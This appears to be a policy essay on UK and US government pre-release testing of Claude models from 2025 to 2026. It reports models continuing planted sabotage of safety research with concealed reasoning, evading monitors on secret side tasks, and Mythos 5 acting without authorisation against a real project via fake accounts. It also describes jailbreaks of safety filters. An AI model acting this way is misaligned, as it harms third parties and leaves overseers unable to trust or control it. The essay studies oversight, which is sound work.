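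It is harder to say whether they changed a release. The testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment", so some were present in a system the public was already using. Anthropic does not date the redesign, which may have come before Opus 4 went on sale in May or well after. It also does not say how many attacks succeeded, how long the testers needed for them or how long each repair took. It does not separate the two institutes' work, so the UK institute's share of the findings is unclear.

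Anthropic's statements about Opus 4.1 also appear to contradict each other. In August it wrote that it had conducted no new government evaluations before releasing the model. In September it wrote that the institutes had evaluated the classifiers, on models like Opus 4 and 4.1, "prior to deployment". The most likely explanation is that the first statement concerns the model's own abilities and the second concerns its classifiers, which were being tested continuously anyway. But someone who read only the August document would have concluded that no government had tested Opus 4.1 in any form before its launch.

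The account is Anthropic's own and does not quote the institutes. It ends by thanking them and encouraging other developers to work with them too. Companies seldom publicise work that makes them look bad, but this account is fairly credible because Anthropic describes repeated failures of a defence it had promoted as a precaution against mass-casualty weapons, including one failure it had not yet fixed. The weaknesses it admits are also the kind one would expect from UK AISI's published results from 2024.

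Anthropic concluded that "comprehensive model access" makes government testing more effective, and that documentation let testers aim at the most valuable targets instead of "searching blindly". It also said that long collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation. At critical times, its staff were in daily contact with the testers. Anthropic believed the institutes had also improved its thinking on what evidence it needed, how to monitor a model in use and how quickly it could respond to an incident.

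UK AISI had asked for much of this in 2024, and Anthropic had now tried it and publicly recommended it. Later tests can fairly be compared with these terms, and a few days of access to an ordinary version of a model will look limited by comparison.

### Whether testers and company were too close

In February 2025, the British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. This changed the government's position as a tester, because the technology department's ministers, who were responsible for UK AISI, now also hoped that Claude would improve those services. If the institute had found Claude dangerous, a damning report would have embarrassed them as well as Anthropic.

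The testing also brought the two sides closer. UK AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 partly with an unreleased version of an auditing tool that Anthropic had shared and a scenario from Anthropic's own research. A tester that uses the developer's tools may miss the same problems the developer misses. Anthropic then published UK AISI's findings in its own document, next to its comments. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered the findings, but it chose where they appeared, and UK AISI had few other outlets where the public would have looked for them.

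Some of these concerns have good answers. By November, UK AISI had built its own software on top of the borrowed tool and found that its simulated work sessions were more realistic than the basic version's, so it was testing the tool as well as using it. Close contact also helped the work on safeguards. Outsiders could not have found some of those weaknesses in the time available, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have given its list of known flaws to people it didn't trust. A friendly relationship can do little to distort that kind of test, because each attack either succeeds or fails.

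Dependence on a developer's goodwill can do more harm where testers have to use judgement, for example in deciding whether a model's odd behaviour merits a warning, and more still when they decide what to publish. UK AISI's chief scientist had said openly that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with developers. It depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next model, which gave it a stronger motive to keep quiet about a bad result than to overlook one. In 2025 the testers found many problems with the safeguards, and the public heard about them from Anthropic, which is at least consistent with that motive.

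## Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and could often turn them into working attacks. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, under the name Project Glasswing.

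### Why governments wanted access

Whoever first finds a flaw in widely used software can repair it, or exploit it until somebody else notices. Governments do both, and their networks run largely on the same software as everyone else's. A government with access to Mythos Preview could search its own systems for flaws before a hostile state got a similar model. It could also check how dangerous the model was, while a government without access had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish.

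The restricted release also meant that UK AISI could test Mythos Preview only if Anthropic gave it access. When the institute missed a model before launch, it could usually test the model afterwards as a paying customer, as it could have done with Claude 3, but Mythos Preview was not on general sale.

Officials also had less time to prepare than they had thought. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. UK AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

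American officials wanted to use the model while part of their government was trying to blacklist Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing the model's use across the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was already using it.

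Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's publicity, but it makes government testing more useful, because if two companies had such models, someone independent of both needed to compare them on the same tasks.

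### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April, the UK AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. One used separate hacking challenges like those of 2024. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges two difficulty levels lower.

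Real attacks require many such skills in sequence, so UK AISI had also built practice networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, which UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

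Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But for an attacker who can try again, a single success matters more than the exact rate. UK AISI also found that the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, and expected it to do better with a higher limit.

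However, the network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

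UK AISI did not say when it received the model, but it almost certainly had a version of Mythos Preview before the restricted release. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had shared a "pre-release snapshot" with outside partners for hacking tests. It did not name the partners, but they reported the same two results as UK AISI, a first success on a corporate network and a failure on an industrial one. Their description of the ranges also reappears almost word for word in the system card for Mythos 5, where Anthropic attributes it to UK AISI.

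UK AISI probably had the model for less than six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic first let its staff use an early version widely on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, after a special 24-hour safety review, and is unlikely to have given it to outsiders any sooner. An unnamed outside tester, perhaps also UK AISI, wrote that it had been "severely time constrained" in testing how well the model could do AI research. It is unclear whether the three successes in ten came from the early version or a later one.

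Anthropic probably kept its spoken promise of 2023 for Mythos Preview, and UK AISI seems to have had the model before the Glasswing partners. But Anthropic disclosed less about this access than it had for several models in 2025. It wrote only that "government organizations" were among the outside groups that tested the model for hacking, loss of control, weapons and manipulation. That does little to meet its Seoul commitment on disclosure. Readers learned of the British hacking tests from UK AISI, which published them itself.

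Anthropic attributed the restricted release to its own findings, and there is no sign that those tests led to it. The company wrote more generally that it had considered the outside results when assessing the model's risks.

UK AISI's access continued after April. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the institute reported in mid-May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The increase from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance in samples this small. The "Cooling Tower" results are stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

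### Mythos 5 and an unfinished test

Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview on 9 June, in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the safeguards on hacking, went to a small number of vetted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional filters. When the filters detected a risky request about hacking or biology, most versions of the product passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

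UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's system card, the new model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts but did not complete "Cooling Tower". UK AISI had also built a new 23-step range called "Doing Life", with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences. No model had got past step 21, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

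Governments therefore had little new to fear from the model's abilities, since UK AISI had examined something similar in April. But the public could now use the model, and only Fable 5's filters blocked access to its hacking abilities. UK AISI received the final version of those filters before launch and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its staff could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably. They were still improving the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

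Anthropic itself concluded in the card that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It had paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in a public contest that drew about 100,000 attempts and perhaps 1,000 hours of work. They found only two, each of which worked on a single task. But the contest used Opus 4.8 with similar filters, and participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after the filters blocked them. A serious attacker might be able to do both.

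The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. Anthropic expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and UK AISI had not yet obtained a complete long attack. The institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the work took, because it had needed to adapt its methods. Still, its experts had made rapid progress in what it called a "compressed testing window", and Anthropic launched without waiting to see how far they would get. The company planned to keep improving the filters with UK AISI after the launch, although British officials had expected developers to act on such findings before release.

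### Would the models sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their models for research, including safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could hide its own faults or those of its successors. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 for such sabotage in 2025. In spring 2026 it extended the study to two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview, and later to Mythos 5. Anthropic again did not name the tester of Mythos Preview, but the method matches the one UK AISI describes in the later system card.

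The study had two main parts. In one, the model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company while testers watched for unprompted sabotage. In the other, testers gave the model a work record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining the research, then let it continue. A well-behaved model should notice the problem and fix it, or at least stop.

None of the models committed sabotage in the first part. The table shows the results of the second part. The last column shows how often, when a model continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match what it then did or told the user. UK AISI treats such a mismatch as a sign of concealment.

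| Model | Test round | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning did not match output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before April release | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before April release | 3% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview, two unreleased versions | Before April release | 12%, later 7% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview, released version | Before June release | 2% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before June release | 1% | 15% |
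| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before June release | 1% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Before June release | 14% | 69% |

Early access let the testers see the behaviour change during development. The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 12% to 7% between the two unreleased versions, and the released version scored 2% in the June round. Changes UK AISI had made to its method may explain some of the drop to 2%. Anthropic wrote that it was "disappointed" by the April result, though it considered the weakness fairly narrow. It did not report changing the model in response.

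With Mythos 5 the rate rose to 14%, the highest for any model in either round. UK AISI called the increase "noteworthy" but was unsure what it meant for real use, because a model may never encounter a record of sabotage it did not begin. It suggested that the weakness could still matter if, for example, a small unauthorised action grew into a larger one, or one misbehaving copy of a model led others astray by handing over its work. Mythos 5 did better on partial refusals to help with safety research, which occurred in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the other three models in the June round.

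As in 2025, the models in the first part may have behaved well because they recognised a test. In the spring, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of these cases. For the June round, UK AISI worked with Anthropic and others to make the scenarios more realistic, and Mythos 5 never mentioned a test in them. But when the testers asked it to tell a real work record from an imitation, it was right 84% of the time, more often than any model they compared it with, so it could have recognised the tests without saying so.

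The more realistic scenarios also depended on access that ordinary customers do not get. Anthropic gave the testers the probabilities that the model assigned to certain words in its output.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Recent Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors that text for misconduct by the models its own staff use. This works only if the text shows what a model is about to do. This was especially important to check in Mythos 5 because technical errors had exposed its reasoning to training signals in a small fraction of its training. A model trained that way might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before.

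UK AISI examined this before the launch, apparently in the first government test of its kind on an unreleased Claude model. In the first of two experiments, Mythos 5 had to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one, and a second AI system tried to catch it. The model completed the harmful task more than 60% of the time against a weak monitor that saw only its actions. That monitor scored below 60% on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. A better monitor caught far more but still missed some. Mythos 5 could often do both tasks without writing any reasoning about them, although its attacks were then usually less subtle.

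In the second experiment, UK AISI told each model to control its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this could also leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Mythos 5 obeyed 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, and that this trend could undermine the monitoring of reasoning as a safeguard. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but considered it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview at secretly completing a second task.

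Anthropic has the better case on this narrow point. UK AISI's second experiment also found Mythos Preview better at controlling its reasoning, so the institute's broader conclusion rests mostly on the first experiment. The institute also listed serious limits. It had not tested Anthropic's actual monitoring system, its tasks were simple and covered few situations, and it had made only limited efforts to get the best performance from the models or the monitors. It did little to check whether Mythos 5 detected that it was being tested, and nothing to prevent this. A third experiment, on whether the model would cheat at impossible tasks, was inconclusive, partly because time ran out.

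The work changed how Anthropic tests its models. UK AISI had pointed out that tests of how well a model can control its reasoning depend heavily on how the tester words the instruction, and it gave Anthropic better wording. Mythos 5 showed much more control with this wording than with the standard one, a larger increase than for any other model tested. Anthropic concluded that ordinary tests could substantially understate this ability.

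### CAISI and the quarrel with the Pentagon

The part played by the American institute, CAISI, is much harder to establish. On 5 May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced testing agreements with other developers in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". CAISI had renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan, or, as MeriTalk put it, the Trump administration's priorities. The updated memorandum with Anthropic existed by 5 May, but nobody seems to have announced when the two sides agreed it or what it requires.

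CAISI had the means to test both Mythos models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it did. Anthropic's reference to "government organizations" testing Mythos Preview implies at least two. One of them may have been CAISI, or equally the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude models for years. The Mythos 5 system card has several sections on UK AISI's work and none on CAISI's. CAISI may have asked for secrecy, as American results on weapons and hacking could well be classified.

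Other American agencies had Mythos models. The Next Web (2026) reported on 24 June that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks. Parts of the intelligence services were testing it, and so was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The US government therefore had many chances to learn about the models' capabilities without CAISI. But an agency that uses a model to find security flaws may never examine the model's safeguards, and it has little reason to tell the public or the British what it learns.

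The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably did not interrupt CAISI's work. The dispute began over limits that the company wanted on military use of its products. Axios reports that the Pentagon moved in February to cut Anthropic off, while Fortune (2026) reports that the department declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after contract talks failed. The two dates most likely refer to the first announcement and the formal designation. Anthropic sued, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that two lawsuits were still under way.

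The designation concerned defence contracts, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce. Two months after the designation, the Commerce spokesperson still described the partnership with Anthropic as ongoing. Even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview in April. The dispute may have slowed particular tests or strained relations, but no source reports that CAISI lost access because of it.

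### The June order and the export controls

The president then issued an executive order on AI, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates to 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly avoided creating a licence requirement. Officials could hardly have set up that framework, let alone completed a 30-day test under it, in the week before the launch.

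On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

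Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), it did so to ensure it complied with a ban on access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Mythos Preview seems to have remained available, since Breaking Defense reported that experts did not believe the NSA's version was affected.

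The government did not publish the letter at the time (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), but Reuters obtained a copy. Accounts of the reason for the order differ. According to Kim's summary of the Reuters story, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The Next Web connected the order with a dispute over a reported jailbreak. Both may be true, because a jailbreak would let foreign spies use abilities that Fable 5's filters were meant to block. Nothing links the reported jailbreak to the one UK AISI had found.

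The dates in the press look inconsistent mainly because access came back in stages. By 27 June, when Fortune reported the decision, Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either family of models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Lawfare dates the models' return to 1 July, presumably because Anthropic needed until then to switch them back on.

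This episode makes it a little less likely that CAISI had completed a thorough test of Fable 5 before launch. If it had, the government could have raised its concerns while Anthropic could still delay the release. But the decision may have been based on intelligence about foreign states, or on a jailbreak that appeared only afterwards, and an earlier test would not have helped in either case.

The controls also showed that Anthropic could not guarantee Britain's access by itself. UK AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards at launch, and most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under American law. Anthropic therefore appears to have needed a US licence to let them continue. No source reports whether it obtained one or whether the testing stopped. Under the Bletchley Park statement, the developer's home government was supposed to ensure testing and share the results with others.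 In June 2026, the US government could instead block a friendly government's testers through an order unrelated to them.

### The incident of July 2026

In July, after access had returned, UK AISI ran hacking tests on Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions the testers had not authorized. It acted against a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

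This test took place after release, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic gave UK AISI the model in time. It also doesn't show that Fable 5 would have done the same for an ordinary user, because the filters should have caught the hacking requests. But Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 without those filters, so the institute's finding applied to a product already in use. The tests before launch had found no unprompted sabotage, but they covered research inside a simulated company, and the model was good at telling simulations from reality. A live connection gave the testers a more realistic view of its behaviour.

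The same connection put people at risk who had never agreed to take part. A version without safeguards needs stronger isolation than the one customers get. UK AISI could probably have recorded the attempts without letting them reach a real project, though the test would have been somewhat less realistic. A developer that hands over an unprotected model therefore has good reason to ask how the institute will contain it. The risk is a much stronger reason to agree on test conditions in advance than to refuse the test.

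## Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, September to November 2026: UK access stopped and resumed

UK AISI still had early access to Anthropic's models in July 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released that month, included the institute's hacking tests on simulated networks. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model so far, without giving the institute early access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give British testers new models until American officials had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October, and UK AISI tested Anthropic's next flagship before its release in November.

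| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear, probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |

### A launch for American organisations

As in June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, with filters that block risky work in biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through "trusted access programs", according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the recipients as vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

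The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

The announcement did not make clear what this meant for UK AISI. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute, although it had given comparable American organisations access. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026) reported that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged later in September that the institute had not received the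 model. He also said that it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

The Cabinet Office said publicly that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. But the Financial Times reported that officials privately saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration and feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

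Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving UK AISI out. It had been more open in 2025, when it released two less important models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, without new government tests. It disclosed this in the system cards and explained why.

### Was it the first time?

According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch. Kelly said Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

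Haiku 4.5 disproves the broader claim. The Financial Times's version excludes Haiku 4.5 by using the word "major", but it still covers Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's flagship of March 2024, which very probably went on sale without a British test.

The claim is accurate if "kept from" means taking away something the institute already had. Anthropic and UK AISI apparently had no working arrangement when Claude 3 came out, but by September 2026 the institute had been testing Claude models for more than two years. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic flagship known to have missed a British test after such tests had become routine, so the practical difficulty that partly excused Anthropic in the case of Claude 3 can't explain the missed test.

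### The version the public got

Nobody has reported that UK AISI received Fable 5.1 before its release either. According to the system card, the two products share "identical model weights", so an institute that had tested one would have learned a lot about the other. In the card's summary, Anthropic named METR as an outside tester and did not mention any government. None of the card's section headings refers to UK AISI, whereas the card for Mythos 5 had several sections on the institute's work. British testers may have had some limited access to Fable 5.1 that neither side mentioned, but de Zoete would have had every reason to mention it when defending the institute's relations with developers.

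After the launch, UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but this was a poor substitute for early access. The model's filters, like those of Fable 5, could pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed review of the system card, reports that Anthropic found this made Fable 5.1's results on hacking tasks almost identical to those of Opus 4.8. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore have measured mostly the older model. To test the new one, UK AISI would have had to break the filters or get Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic.

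It is unclear whether Anthropic later gave the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted on 10 September that neither side had disclosed a plan to do so. Two weeks later, the press still described the model as withheld. Reports of the October reversal concern models not yet released, and none mentions Anthropic providing Mythos 5.1.

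### What British testers might have found

Three of UK AISI's findings on Mythos 5 called for a second look at its successor.

UK AISI had concluded in June that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, and Anthropic had disagreed in part. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considered this "weak evidence" that the model might be harder to monitor. Its own tests gave mixed results. On LinuxArena, a test of secret tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 22% without written reasoning and 14% with it, both new highs for a Claude model. On SHADE-Arena, another such test, it scored 25%, down from Mythos 5's 29%. Tests by a second team with its own scenarios would have been especially useful here, and UK AISI had already run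 such experiments on the previous model.

The strength of the filters was also an open question. UK AISI had needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used private testers for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs tried about 6,700 prompts without success, and a third firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that found almost nothing.

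Anthropic's own automated test suggests that the filters had barely changed, which makes these results less reassuring than they look. An attacking program that could make 400 attempts and go back a step after a failure succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. If the filters were about as strong as before, UK AISI might well have broken them again. The private testers may have been less skilled at this than UK AISI, or they may have used a stricter definition of success. Anthropic reported no "critical severity" jailbreak, which is one that adds real capability, works across many tasks, and is easy to discover and turn into an attack. A jailbreak that produced answers to single questions would not necessarily meet that standard.

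In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test. According to Ticong, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic later ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that these figures do not predict behaviour in real use. The improvement is large, but 30% is still high, and UK AISI, which had discovered the problem, could have checked the improvement with its own set-up.

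Anthropic removed an experienced outside tester from its preparations just as it was becoming less sure of its own assessment. It had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests.

### The White House request and Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

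The evidence for the request is good. Politico's sources were the official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and none of the accounts includes a White House denial.

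It is less certain whether UK AISI got early access to Opus 5.5. A subheading in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described it as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. But the headline says only that the companies "could" withhold models, and neither company had replied to Kelly's questions. According to The Next Web, Politico's example of Anthropic's compliance was Mythos 5.1. UK AISI probably did not get early access to Opus 5.5 either, because the model came out while Anthropic seemed to be following the request. However, American officials could have finished with it early and let the British have it for a few days.

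As worded, the request let Britain have each model once the Americans had finished testing it, but that could easily mean no British test before release. If American testers used all of the 30 days before launch that the president's June order envisaged, UK AISI would get the model on launch day, unless the company gave the Americans a model earlier or delayed a product to allow a British test. In 2024, the two institutes had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same time and shared the results.

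### Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos 5.1?

Many accounts give the White House request as the reason UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. In a summary of reports from the Telegraph and the Guardian, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models, "prompting" Anthropic to restrict access. Neither Anthropic nor the US government has confirmed this.

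Butcher dates the order to September, but the model went on sale on 1 September. Any pre-release test would have had to take place in August or earlier, so a September request came too late to prevent one. Most likely the press dated the request by when Politico published its story, and the request, or some less formal pressure, came earlier. The senior official described an existing practice, telling Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

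That statement also has a problem, because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, plainly a frontier model, before its release in early September, within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch. If the policy only required Americans to test first, they may have finished with Astra in time for UK AISI to test it before release. Otherwise the official was exaggerating, or the policy applied to Anthropic before it applied to OpenAI. The policy also can't be very old, since UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its June release and Opus 5 in July.

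A rule about who tests first doesn't fully explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. American organisations were using the model from 1 September, but UK AISI still did not have it later that month. Either the US government had not finished reviewing a model that Anthropic was already supplying to American customers, or some other restriction applied.

In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the US government would now have to approve the lists of partners who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* connects the change with Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves the release of AI models, and described the companies' participation as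 voluntary.

The denial covers only the release, so the government could still have decided who was on the list. After the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason not to test how voluntary the arrangement was. Its September announcement also fits CNBC's story, because a company free to choose its own partners would not need to coordinate with the US government before adding foreign ones.

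UK AISI is a tester, not a commercial partner, so the approval of partner lists might not have covered it. Ticong points out that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a US government review. But an official who had to approve every private company on a list would probably have expected a say in a foreign government's access too. The European Union's experience supports this, because its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, and began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. That looks more like a general limit on foreign access than a dispute with Britain.

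Anthropic may also have been motivated by the July incident, after which it paused some outside hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring. It might have been reluctant to give an even more capable model, without safeguards, to the institute whose test had just reached a real project. No source reports this as the reason, and there are good arguments against it. Anthropic could have given UK AISI the filtered version, or limited the institute to tests without an internet connection. It could also have said publicly that it wanted better containment first, which would have been easy to defend.

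Anthropic also does not seem to have been turning against outside scrutiny in general. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that, on the day the story spread, Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

The most likely explanation is therefore pressure from the US government, or Anthropic's wish to avoid more of it. How much this excuses Anthropic depends on whether, by late August, officials had asked it to withhold the model or it had guessed what they wanted. Either way, it did not have to keep quiet about the reason. A sentence in the system card would have partly met its Seoul commitment on disclosure. Anthropic may have thought this would embarrass the White House.

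### Precedent, exception or policy

Most public judgments of the episode date from the two weeks before Politico's story, when Anthropic appeared to have acted on its own, and some now look more accurate than others.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. That difference in capacity is the strongest argument that the loss mattered outside Britain. If the better-equipped institute drops out, the public loses findings that the American test does not duplicate. Most of what the public has learned from government tests of Claude since 2025 came from UK AISI.

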